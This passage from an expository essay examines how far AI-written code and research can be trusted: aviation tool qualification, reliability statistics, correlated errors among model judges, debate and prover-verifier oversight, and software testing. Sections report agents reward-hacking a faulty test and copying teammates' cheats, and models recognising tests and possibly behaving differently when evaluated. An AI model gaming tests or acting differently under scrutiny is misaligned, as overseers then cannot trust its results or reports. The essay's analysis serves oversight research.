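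Knowing a language model's faults is also less useful than knowing a compiler's. If a compiler mistranslates a particular kind of loop, its maker can warn users to avoid writing such loops, but people can seldom describe so exactly what triggers a language model's mistakes.

### Whether randomness disqualifies a model

Many engineers argue more simply that nobody can qualify a language model because its output is random. Charrier (2026), who works for the software company Wind River, presented this view in *AI-Based Tooling* at a June workshop on using Linux in safety-critical systems. Charrier said that AI results are probabilistic approximations and do not really fit a process built on determinism. A EUROCAE page likewise describes AI systems as having "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities".

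The randomness is fairly easy to remove. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text, and the program that runs it usually chooses among them at random. Engineers can make it always choose the most probable piece, or reuse the same random numbers. If the computer groups its calculations differently, small rounding differences can still change the result, but engineers who control the hardware and software can prevent that too.

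DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C, allowed engineers to qualify only deterministic tools, meaning tools that give the same output for the same input in the same environment. A stored model set up to do this would meet that definition, but it would be no more likely to write correct code, since it could make the same mistake every time.

Randomness also does little harm when something else checks the output. The engineers check the file that the model wrote and install that same file in the aircraft, so it doesn't matter whether the model would write it again. The checker can also be random, as Freivalds' test is, if its users know how often it will miss an error.

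Charrier's other questions are more important, and removing the randomness does not answer any of them. He asked how developers had trained the model, whether anyone could estimate its rates of missed errors and false alarms, and whether anyone could explain how it reached a decision.

### Regulators and engineers in 2026

Aviation regulators have so far applied their existing approach to AI tools. In a paper for a conference in September 2026, EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation safety agency, wrote that tools may not need qualification if people fully and independently verify their outputs. Where nobody does this and safety depends on the output, EASA wants engineers to qualify the tool, and to do so more strictly the greater the risk. This restates the DO-178C principle more generally. The paper does not explain how to qualify a language model, and it lists such models among emerging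 technologies to be discussed at a separate event.

EASA has more specific work under way. Waller's slides in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* list "Trustworthy AI tools" as a separate line of work for 2024 to 2027. In June, EASA (2026) released its latest draft guidance for comment. The draft covers more kinds of AI, as well as operations where there might be no person present, but it is mainly about AI that takes part in aviation operations, rather than AI that helps engineers write ordinary software.

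The FAA's roadmap for AI safety calls for using existing aviation requirements, treating AI as a tool rather than a human, and assigning clear responsibility to the people involved. In mid-2026, the consultancy JDA Solutions found no FAA rule or circular specifically for aircraft designs produced with AI (*BWB and AI*, 2026). It expected the agency to hold such designs to existing safety requirements and not to accept AI output in place of engineering judgement.

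EUROCAE and the engineering society SAE are preparing a joint standard, ED-324/ARP6983. It covers aeronautical products that contain AI, so it may not settle much about AI as a programming tool. EUROCAE had aimed to publish it by 30 June 2026, but that month ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026), from the project that ran the Linux workshop, gave the end of the year as the planned date. ELISA also lists ISO 22440, a standard on AI and functional safety from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) that was still a draft in June. Its appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools addresses tool approval most directly.

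Working engineers disagree more about how far to extend the use of these tools than about their present use. Thomas and Wagner (2026), in *Culture Clashes*, classify uses of language models by how independently the model acts, what effect its output has, and how easily people can observe that output. The last two criteria resemble impact and error detection in ISO 26262, and the model's independence is an addition. They warn against both rejecting the tools without justification and relying on them too much, and conclude that language models can bring substantial benefits but are a significant source of risk without safeguards.

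Charrier concluded that projects need a human in the loop until the qualification standard changes. This is right in practice for complex flight software, because the available checkers can't cover the whole review. But the current rules already allow a qualified checker to take over the parts of the review that engineers can specify exactly, whether a person or an AI wrote the code.

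## How much trust a track record can support

People can rarely predict what will make a language model fail, but they can count how often it has failed. Past use of a tool sometimes counts as evidence under safety standards, and scientists trust a colleague partly because earlier results held up. Statistics can quantify how much trust such a record supports, which is often less than people expect.

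Reliability is the probability that a system does what its users need, without failure, for a stated number of tasks or hours under stated conditions. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, argues that the conditions include who is using the system, because two people may give the same program very different inputs. The number of faults in a program is a poor guide to its reliability. Zhao cites a study of large IBM products in which about a third of the faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of running. Over 50 years, removing 100 of those faults would prevent one failure, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent ten.

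### What a run without failures shows

Suppose a system fails on a proportion p of its tasks, and each task is an independent random draw from the work people will give it. The chance that it completes n tasks without failing is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that a clean run leaves plausible, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. After 300 tasks without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. If the rate were higher, a run that long without a failure would happen less than one time in 20. For 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/n. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) gives the same rule for continuously running software, with hours in place of tasks.

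The probability that the rate is below 3/n depends on what someone had reason to believe before the run as well as on the run itself, so the bound does not mean that this probability is 95%. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered an observer who starts with no beliefs about the system. After t hours without failure, this observer should give it a t/(t + s) chance of lasting another s hours. A program that has run for 1,000 hours would then have an even chance of lasting 1,000 more, but only a one in ten chance of lasting 9,000 more.

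### Sampling a large batch of AI results

Suppose a company posts 100,000 AI-written results, and someone wants to show that fewer than 1% are wrong. At 95% confidence, they must draw 299 at random, check each one fully and find no errors. (0.99^299 is just under 0.05, and 0.99^298 is just over.) To show that fewer than 0.1% are wrong, they need 2,995 checks with no errors. To allow for one error and still claim that fewer than 1% are wrong, they must plan to check 473.

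The number of results checked matters much more than the share. *A Discipline-Agnostic AI Literacy Course for Academic Research* (Gogovi, 2026) recommends checking a 25% sample of the information that AI tools extract directly from papers, which it considers enough for most research purposes. In a set of 40 entries, that means checking ten, and ten clean checks can't rule out nine errors in the set. If there are 4,000 entries, the same share means 1,000 checks, which, if all are clean, rule out more than ten errors in the whole set.

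The sample can be somewhat smaller for a batch like OpenAI's October release, because it covers much of the batch. If 225 of the 722 manuscripts were checked and no errors were found, that would support "under 1% wrong". At one week per check, the work would still take one specialist more than four years. In a batch this small, "under 0.1%" would mean no errors, and OpenAI has already withdrawn three manuscripts, or 0.4%. There may be more errors, since hardly anyone can have read most of the papers closely by the day after the release.

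These figures assume that reviewers notice every error, which Ladkin and Littlewood list as a condition for using the method. If reviewers miss one error in five, the number of checks needed rises from 299 to 373. The miss rate may well be higher for difficult material. Zhao cites a study of several families of language models in which people overlooked some wrong answers, particularly on hard questions.

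### Errors in long chains of work

A low error rate per step can still leave a long piece of work unreliable. If an argument depends on all of its 100 steps and each has a 99% chance of being right, the chance that the whole argument is sound is 0.99^100, or about 37%. At 99.9% per step, this rises to about 90%. To reach 99% for the whole argument, each step can fail only about once in 10,000 times, and showing that from a track record takes about 30,000 steps without an error.

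This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that nobody corrects them. If the errors are concentrated in a few chains, more chains are sound. With an average error rate of 1% per step, the share of sound chains could be anywhere from none to 99%, depending on how the errors are distributed. An AI agent that runs tests as it works can also catch some of its own mistakes, and a proof assistant rejects faulty formal steps.

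Measurements on software tasks fit the simple calculation fairly well. In March 2025 the research organisation METR reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then among the best models, had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a skilled person about an hour, and an 80% chance only on tasks of about 15 minutes. The simple calculation, which assumes the same risk of failure for every minute of work, gives about 19 minutes for 80%. Models can now do much longer tasks, but anyone who needs 99% reliability still has to keep to tasks much shorter than those a model completes half the time.

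### Why testing cannot certify flight software

The best-known reliability requirement in aviation is fewer than 10^−9 catastrophic failures per hour. Littlewood and Strigini do not consider this unreasonable, since a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a one in ten chance of such a failure over 30 years. By the rule above, showing with 99% confidence that a system meets this requirement takes 4.6 × 10^9 hours without a failure, or more than 500,000 years.

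Also in 1993, Butler and Finelli calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that if a system had a 10^−9 chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, testers would wait 1.14 million years on average to see one failure. Running ten copies at once, about as many as they thought testers could usually afford, would cut this to 114,000 years.

Computing is much cheaper now. A million simulated copies could complete 4.6 billion hours in a little over six months. But the simulated flights would have to match real ones extremely closely, and an automatic check would have to detect every failure. If the simulator left out one dangerous situation that occurs once in 100 million flying hours, the true failure rate could be ten times the limit and the test would still show no failures.

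Repairing faults as they appear does not avoid this problem either. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to test data from a program whose failures became rarer as programmers removed bugs. The trend implied that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the target, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini saw no way to gain confidence in a repair except another long run without failure.

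### Adding other grounds for confidence

The 3/n rule uses only the count of clean runs, but people usually know more. They may know, for example, that a program is simple or that someone has proved part of it correct. Bayesian inference can combine such knowledge with the record, but it normally needs a probability for every possible failure rate, which experts can rarely give. Conservative Bayesian inference needs only one or two statements from the expert and uses worst-case assumptions for everything else.

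Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, consider an expert who is 99% confident that a system fails on fewer than one demand in 2,000. In the worst case consistent with this, the system fails at exactly that rate if the expert is right and fails every time if the expert is wrong. The chance of failure on the next demand is then

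0.99 × 0.0005 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.0105,

which is more than 20 times the rate the expert believes in. But a system that always fails can't survive even one demand. After 50 clean demands, the worst case falls to 0.000573. On their own, 50 clean demands would show only that the failure rate is probably below 6%.

This worst case never falls below 0.0005, however long the clean run continues, because the expert said nothing about lower rates. It can fall further if the expert sees some chance that the system has no faults at all. If the expert initially puts that chance at 10%, Bishop and colleagues' formula shows that 10,000 clean demands raise it to about 94%, even on the most pessimistic reading. A formal proof can justify the initial 10%, and the clean run then guards against the chance that the proof covered the wrong thing.

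The weakness is that the strength of the conclusion comes mostly from the expert's initial belief. Littlewood and Strigini show that anyone who needs a typical time to failure of a million hours but tests for only a thousand must more or less believe in the million hours from the start. That belief needs its own evidence, and a developer's good history provides only a little. If a method has produced n successful systems out of n, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that the next one succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After five successes, this is 6/7, or about 86%.

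The Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain shows how engineers can manage with less confidence in software by relying on it less. Its protection software was supposed to fail on no more than one demand in 10,000, but the experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the whole plant found that one in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a simpler hardware system provided a backup. This target was much easier to demonstrate, and extensive testing later supported it.

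Another approach is to rely on a system a little at a time. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes how this could justify certifying a new type of aircraft after only about a thousand test flights. Regulators first need confidence in six months of flying by a small fleet. If the fleet flies those months without failure, that record adds to the evidence for the next six months with more aircraft. Users of AI systems could do the same, but only if the system stayed unchanged long enough to build up such a record.

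### When the model or the work changes

A track record belongs to one version of a system. For a language model, Zhao says the version includes the model itself, the instructions its provider gives it, the documents it can search and the software that routes requests. Zhao also cites measurements of large differences in behaviour between ChatGPT versions only months apart.

An old track record is still evidence after a change, but it can be worth surprisingly little. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a self-driving car that has driven in winter and will now drive in summer. In their example, the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter, yet 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure replace only about 120 summer ones. The car's software stays the same, so the figure does not carry over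 directly to a new AI model, where the system itself has changed.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. But the paper uses "reliability" to mean something other than a low failure rate. Part of its score measures whether a model gets the same result each time it repeats a task, so a model that always fails scores as highly on that part as one that always succeeds. A model that improves from never solving a task to solving it half the time drops from the highest score on that part to the lowest. The result is a warning about unpredictable behaviour, and it doesn't show that newer models fail as often as older ones.

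The tasks change as well as the model. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that a track record supports predictions only if future inputs follow exactly the same distribution as past ones. Their example is a program with a maintenance mode that a rare combination of inputs switches on. A long record without failures gives no evidence about a new use in which this combination occurs if the record never included it. AI research falls far short of their condition because every task is different.

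Two tasks that sound alike can have very different failure rates. Zhao reports that GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, scored 90.9% on one reading-comprehension test and 55.2% on another. If 90% of a user's work was like the first test and 10% like the second, the model would succeed about 87% of the time. With the opposite mix, it would succeed about 59% of the time. People also tend to give better models harder work. A laboratory that does this may find its AI system fails as often as ever, even though each new version would do the old work better.

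### Errors that cluster and systems that notice checks

One mistake can affect several results, as with OpenAI's three withdrawn papers. A random sample can still be used to estimate the error rate in a finished batch, because the batch contains a fixed number of wrong papers and a random draw is equally likely to pick one whether or not they share a cause. Shared mistakes matter when someone uses the sample to predict the next batch. If 300 papers with no errors found come from only 30 families, and the papers in each family are either all right or all wrong, they count as about 30 trials. The upper bound on the failure rate for new families is then about 10% instead of 1%.

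According to *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), a cautious assessor who doubts that the tests are independent and has little other evidence may even become less confident as clean tests accumulate, because a poor system would also produce a long perfect run if the tests kept repeating each other. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) identifies conditions under which such doubts hardly change the conclusion. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, note that small departures from independence can have a significant effect. The safest course is to vary the tests and record which ones share a source.

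A system that can tell when someone is checking it poses a different problem. Volkswagen's diesel cars recognised official emissions tests and reduced their pollution only during them. Language models also have some ability to recognise tests. In 2025 Needham and colleagues reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro, given one transcript from a test and one from real use, could tell which was which about 83% of the time. A model that behaved differently when tested could build up a perfect record in trials and fail in use, though this result doesn't show that Gemini behaved differently.

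Random sampling still works if people draw the sample after the system has finished, because the system can't go back and take more care over the 299 results they choose. In a trial before deployment, the system could take more care over the test tasks, so checks on real output are better evidence than an error-free trial.

### What a model's stated confidence adds

People could avoid much of this work if a model's stated confidence showed which of its answers were doubtful. A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its success rate, so that it is right on 80% of the tasks where its stated confidence is 80%. It has good discrimination if its confidence tends to be higher on the tasks it gets right than on those it gets wrong. A model that succeeds on 80% of tasks and gives 80% confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a reader choose which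 answers to check.

Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* reports that calibration has improved noticeably in recent leading models, while discrimination has not improved consistently across benchmarks. Users can therefore trust a model's estimate of how often it is right more than its choice of which results need attention.

A model's confidence ratings can make sampling more efficient even if they separate right results from wrong ones imperfectly. Suppose a model marks 200 of its 1,000 results as doubtful. A reviewer checks 100 of these and finds 30 wrong, then checks 100 of the other 800 and finds one wrong. Pooling the two samples would suggest that 15.5% of all the results are wrong. Weighting each sample by the size of its group gives 60 + 8 = 68 wrong results, or 6.8%. The reviewer has found many of the errors without distorting the estimate, but only because both samples were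 random. Checking only the doubtful results would miss any errors among the 800 results that the model did not mark.

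## Agreement between checkers, and AI systems that check AI systems

If a reviewer misses 10% of errors, an obvious remedy is to add a second reviewer. Two such reviewers will both miss only 1% of errors if they fail independently, meaning that the second is no more likely to miss an error that the first missed than any other error.

Often they are more likely to. Suppose each reviewer misses a share p of errors, and c is the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if they fail independently and 1 if they miss exactly the same errors. The share that both miss is

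p² + c × p × (1 − p).

With p = 10% and c = 0.5, this comes to 1% + 4.5% = 5.5%. The second reviewer then catches only 45% of the errors that get past the first, instead of 90%.

A common-mode failure occurs when several checkers fail on the same case for the same reason. For example, two programs that sort invoices by date will both put an invoice in the wrong place if they read 03/04 as 3 April when the supplier meant 4 March.

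### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In N-version programming, separate teams each write a version of a program from the same specification. A computer runs them all and uses the answer most of them give. Its supporters, led by Algirdas Avizienis at UCLA, hoped that separate teams would seldom make the same mistakes. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such versions fail independently.

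Researchers had students at two American universities write 27 versions of a program that decides from radar echoes whether to launch a missile interceptor, and told them not to discuss the work with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random tests and then ran on a million more. The researchers compared its output with that of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests.

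Six of the versions never failed, and even the worst failed on less than 1% of the tests. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 tests, when only about 126 such tests would be expected from their individual failure rates if the failures were independent. On two tests, eight versions failed.

Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. The specification was clear on both points. Having the same teacher can't explain the shared mistakes either, because each of the first ones analysed appeared in versions from both universities.

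Voting still helped a good deal. A single version failed on about 700 tests in a million on average, while three versions voting together failed on about 40. If the versions had failed independently, three voting together would have failed on about 1.

Avizienis and several of his former students objected that the programs came from a class project with casual methods and too little testing. They argued that a stricter process would have removed most of the faults. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990), Knight and Leveson answered that their versions failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates, and that they could find no evidence that their critics had tested independence. They also pointed out that failures in a version by a programmer with more than ten years' experience coincided with failures in a version by a student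 with none.

Knight and Leveson's account is one-sided, but a later NASA study supports them. That study used 20 programs from four universities and also rejected the hypothesis that programs fail independently. John Kelly, one of the critics, took part in it. The critics' point about scale was stronger, since the 27 programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment were at most about 1,000 lines long. Knight and Leveson had already warned that their result might not extend to other programs.

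Butler and Finelli point out in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence for the most critical systems, for the same reason that testing can't certify flight software.

### Why separate work leads to the same mistakes

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained how programmers who never communicate can still produce programs that fail together. Some inputs are harder than others, and they are harder for nearly everyone. For each input x, let θ(x) be the share of all possible programmers whose programs would fail on it. If p is the average of θ over all inputs, the chance that two programs chosen at random both fail is

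p² + the variance of θ.

The variance measures how much the difficulty differs between inputs. It is zero only if every input is equally hard, so in practice the probability that two programs fail together is nearly always higher than p².

The same reasoning applies to reviewers. Suppose 80% of the errors in a manuscript are easy, and every reviewer catches them. The other 20% are hard, and half of all reviewers miss each one. The average reviewer then misses 10% of all the errors. Two reviewers working separately will, on average, both miss a quarter of the hard errors, or 5% of the total. If their misses were independent, they would both miss only 1%.

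Using different methods can help because what is hard for one method may be easy for another. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to different methods by replacing the variance with a covariance. The covariance measures whether the same inputs are hard for both methods, and it can be negative. For example, if one reviewer reads the code, another tests it, and each catches every error the other misses, the two together miss nothing, even if each misses 10% alone.

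### Language models that share errors

Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that people have started experimenting again with writing many versions of the same program, because language models have made this easy. People also use models to check other models' work. Both methods become less reliable the more often different models make the same mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard with 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, against 33% if they had chosen at random. On another, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different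 companies.

Some of this agreement may not reflect shared mistakes by the models. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, and some of the question set's official answers are wrong. If two models both answer correctly when the official answer is wrong, they are counted as sharing an error, so accurate models would appear to share more errors than they do.

Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers to grade the others. Each grader overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, particularly those from its own company, because it marked wrong answers correct when it had made the same mistake. It underestimated stronger models because it marked their correct answers wrong on questions it had got wrong.

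Models can also favour work that resembles their own. Panickssery and colleagues (2024) found that models rated their own summaries above others that people considered equally good. This preference was stronger in models that were better at recognising their own writing. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) found that models acting as judges also favour other models whose answers resemble their own, and that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable.

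Larger panels bring surprisingly little improvement. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The majority verdict of 100 people served as the right answer. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, and a standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

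9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2.

By the same formula, adding more similar judges could never make the panel worth more than about 2.6 votes. The panel was right on 72.0% of the items, and its best member alone was right on 71.8%. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, and when all nine gave the same answer, that answer was wrong about one time in 11. Kohli chose many items on which people disagree, so the panel would probably do better on clearer questions.

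Correlations between pairs can also understate how often a whole group fails. Suppose three checkers each miss half of all errors, and the third misses an error exactly when the first two both miss it or both catch it. Any two are independent, but a quarter of the errors get past all three, twice as many as if all three were fully independent. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on mathematics problems and found that all of them failed on 5.2% of the problems. The correlations between pairs predicted only 2.3%. The 5.2% is only 17 problems, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain, but voting among these models could not have produced a correct answer to any of them.

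A common precaution is to choose a checker from a different company. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested this on 15 models from five families. They used simple classifiers to read from each model's internal activity whether it treated a claim as true. With one kind of classifier, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind of classifier, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. This is because, in the formula for two reviewers, the share that both miss depends on p as well as c. An accurate checker from the same family can therefore be better than a weaker one from a different family.

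Gorbett and colleagues also describe a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. For example, a tester asks both models whether 61 is larger than 72 and, separately, whether it is smaller. If both models answer yes to both questions, they share an error. But if both say that 61 is larger and not smaller, the check misses the error because those answers are consistent with each other.

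### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents that read each other's work can also pick up each other's misconduct. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code could not pass. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test or report the test as faulty. Writing code just to pass the faulty test broke the rules.

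When agents running one OpenAI model worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, the agents could see a record of their teammates' earlier submissions that showed which had been accepted. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Results for other models varied a good deal. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

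Rejecting the cheats did not stop other agents from copying them. In one experiment an AI reviewer read the code and approved 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing a cheat in the record that was nearly always labelled "rejected". Warnings from honest agents worked better. With one cheater on the team and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning reduced this to 12, and a second reduced it to 2.

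Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and honest code could never pass, so the figures don't measure how often agents cheat in ordinary work. They do show that how an agent behaves alone doesn't reliably predict how it behaves in a team. Agents that are supposed to check work independently shouldn't see each other's submissions or verdicts until they have finished.

### Critics and provers

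Instead of voting, AI systems can give reasons that a person or a weaker model checks. A critique model points out possible errors. If it writes "line 40 divides by zero when the list is empty", a programmer can confirm this quickly, however reliable the model has been in the past. A confirmed error is valid even if the critic is very similar to the system that wrote the code. If the critic finds nothing, though, both systems may have missed the same error.

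In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a critic model partly on code where people had deliberately inserted bugs. On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred the critic's critiques to human ones 63% of the time, and the critic caught more bugs than paid human reviewers. It also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and made fewer false reports.

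Even experts may struggle to agree on whether a criticism is good. *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner, 2026) analysed two experts' ratings of AI-written objections to the safety arguments for a car's cruise control and for a particle accelerator. The experts agreed in 42 of 75 cases on how well the cruise-control objections explained the problem, slightly less than chance would give. Chance agreement was high because most of the ratings were high, but the result is still weak evidence that either expert was measuring quality reliably. In *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025), older models were useful assistants for reviewing such safety arguments, but they sometimes invented problems or gave comments too general to act on.

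Prover-verifier training aims to make solutions easier to check. Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in 2024 with school-level mathematics problems. They trained a small model, the verifier, to recognise correct solutions, and a larger model, the prover, to write both correct solutions that the verifier would accept and wrong ones that would fool it. Over repeated rounds, the verifier became harder to fool. People with limited time also became better at judging the honest solutions, although nobody had trained the prover on their judgements. But they became worse at spotting errors in the deceptive ones, so the method does not protect people from a system that is trying to deceive them.

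### Debate

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge. In principle, the judge can then settle a question without checking the whole argument. Suppose system A states the total of a million numbers and system B disputes it. The debate then runs as follows.

1. A states separate totals for the first and second halves of the list, and the judge confirms that they add up to A's overall total.
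2. B chooses the half whose total it disputes.
3. A divides that half in two, and the process repeats until only one number is left.
4. The judge looks up that number in the list.

This takes 20 rounds. If A's original total is wrong, at least one of the halves must be wrong too, so B can always choose a wrong half to dispute. If A is right and answers honestly, every choice B makes leads to a correct number. The judge does 20 additions and looks up one number, and needs only one of the two systems to be honest and competent.

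This works because B can find out which half is wrong. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Christiano described the problem of obfuscated arguments, in which B can't. Suppose A claims that a 600-digit number is prime and divides the claim into 1,000 smaller ones, each stating that a certain range contains no factor. B can tell that the number isn't prime from a quick test that doesn't reveal the factors, but neither system knows which range contains one. If B has to keep choosing smaller ranges until only one number is left for the judge to check, that number will almost certainly not be a factor, and B will lose. B could show the judge the quick test instead, but most false arguments have no such shortcut.

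Letting B win whenever it claims there is a flaw somewhere would not solve the problem, because B could then defeat any true argument that was long enough.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), by Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras, changes B's task from finding the flaw to estimating the probability that each of A's smaller claims is true. A then picks one of these claims and argues that its probability is too high or too low, and the two debate that claim in the same way. In the example, B can give each range a 99.9% chance of containing no factor. To show that one of these estimates is wrong, A would have to know where a factor is, which it doesn't. The researchers prove that, under certain assumptions, an honest system can win with about as much computing power as its opponent.

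One of these assumptions is that true claims have stable arguments, meaning that small changes in the probabilities hardly affect the conclusion. A proof with 1,000 essential steps is not stable, because if B gives each step a 99.9% chance of being right, the chance that every step is right is only about 37% (0.999^1000), even if the proof is correct. So the method suits claims with several separate lines of support better than long proofs, which a proof assistant can check anyway.

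Experiments suggest that debate helps most when the debaters have information that the judge lacks. Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) asked judges to choose between two answers to questions about a story they could not read. The debaters could read it, and a program checked their quotations. Human judges chose correctly 88% of the time with a debate and 60% without. Language models acting as judges chose correctly 76% of the time with a debate and 48% without.

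Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) tested debate on a wider range of tasks, with weaker models judging stronger ones. Debate again helped when the judge could not see the source text. When the judge could see everything but was less capable than the debaters, as in mathematics problems, the results were mixed compared with letting the judge answer alone. This second case is closer to that of a person who has a published proof or program but can't follow it. Both studies used older models, and better debaters may change the results in either direction.

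### Which differences between checkers matter

The easiest way to make checkers differ is to choose them from different makers, but this gives weak protection. Models from different companies share many errors, and two Lean kernels written by different people both accepted the false Collatz proof.

Using different data matters most when checking claims about the world. Ten analyses of the same measurements will share any fault in the instrument, but measurements from another instrument may expose it. Differences in training data probably matter for language models too, but most models have learned from much of the same public text, and companies publish too little about their training data for anyone to compare it properly.

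Using different methods gives better grounds for expecting checkers to fail in different ways. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives the example of aircraft instruments that use different physical principles to estimate speed or altitude. For software, one checker might try to prove a property of the program while another runs it on unusual inputs. Keeping teams apart can also make some mistakes harder to catch. Boeing decided against separately written software versions for its 777 because this would have restricted the communication between software and system engineers that helps catch mistakes in the requirements.

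Eigner and colleagues go further and count agreement between tools as evidence only if the tools are trusted for different reasons, such as formal proof and numerical calculation. Even then, they count it only as evidence that the verdict is right about the artefact, not that the artefact matches the claim. They admit that they assume such tools fail in different cases and have not shown it. Their rule is probably too strict, since three versions of the interceptor program were all ordinary programs and still failed together much less often than a single version failed. But it is a sensible default when nobody has measured how often the checkers fail together.

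People can often measure how much a second checker adds by planting known errors. Suppose they plant 200 errors in some code and the first checker misses 20. If the second catches 18 of those 20, it adds a great deal, at least for errors of that kind. If it catches only two, its agreement with the first is little extra evidence that the code is correct, even if it catches 90% of all the planted errors.

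## Tests and human review for code too long to read

Developers check most software by running tests and having colleagues read the changes, without a formal proof or a qualified tool. When an AI system writes hundreds of thousands of lines, colleagues can read only a small part of them, so the decision to use the program depends mostly on the tests.

### What a passing test suite establishes

A test runs a program on some input and compares what happens with what should happen. If every test in a suite passes, that version of the program met the stated conditions on those inputs and on that computer, and any broader claim about the program is an inference.

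A sorting program that passes tests on fifty piles of invoices might still fail on an empty pile, take an hour on a large one, or delete the original files, if no test checks for these things. The tests can also be wrong. If the tester wrote down the wrong order for one pile, a correct program will fail that test, and a programmer may then introduce an error to make it pass.

Testing every input is rarely possible. A function that takes two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 possible inputs, or about 3.4 × 10^38. Trying them all at a billion tests a second would take about 10^22 years. Testers therefore have to choose inputs, and for each one they need a reference, meaning some way to decide whether the output is right.

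In example tests, someone writes down each input with its expected output. These tests are good for recording known requirements and old bugs, but they cover only the cases somebody thought of.

Differential testing runs two programs on the same input and compares their outputs, as the Csmith researchers did with compilers. If one is an older program that people already rely on, testers don't have to write down the expected outputs and can use millions of real inputs. A match shows only that the new program behaves like the old one on that input, so both could be wrong.

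In random testing, a program generates the inputs. The reference for judging the results can then be quite weak, such as a rule that the code being tested must never crash. It can also be a property that should hold for any input, such as that a sorted list of invoices is in date order and contains the same invoices as the input. Random inputs easily miss rare conditions. If a fault occurs for only one value of a 32-bit number, a million random tests have about a 0.02% chance of finding it. Coverage-guided fuzzers improve the odds by keeping any input that reaches a new part of the code and trying variations on it.

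Mutation testing measures how well a program's tests catch faults. A tool makes many copies of the program, plants one small fault in each, such as a deleted line or "later than" in place of "earlier than", and runs the tests on every copy. If the tests catch 180 of 200 planted faults, the mutation score is 90%. This score is more informative than a count of the lines the tests run, because a test can run every line and check nothing. Some of the 20 missed changes won't affect what the program does, and someone has to separate those from the faults the tests should have caught.

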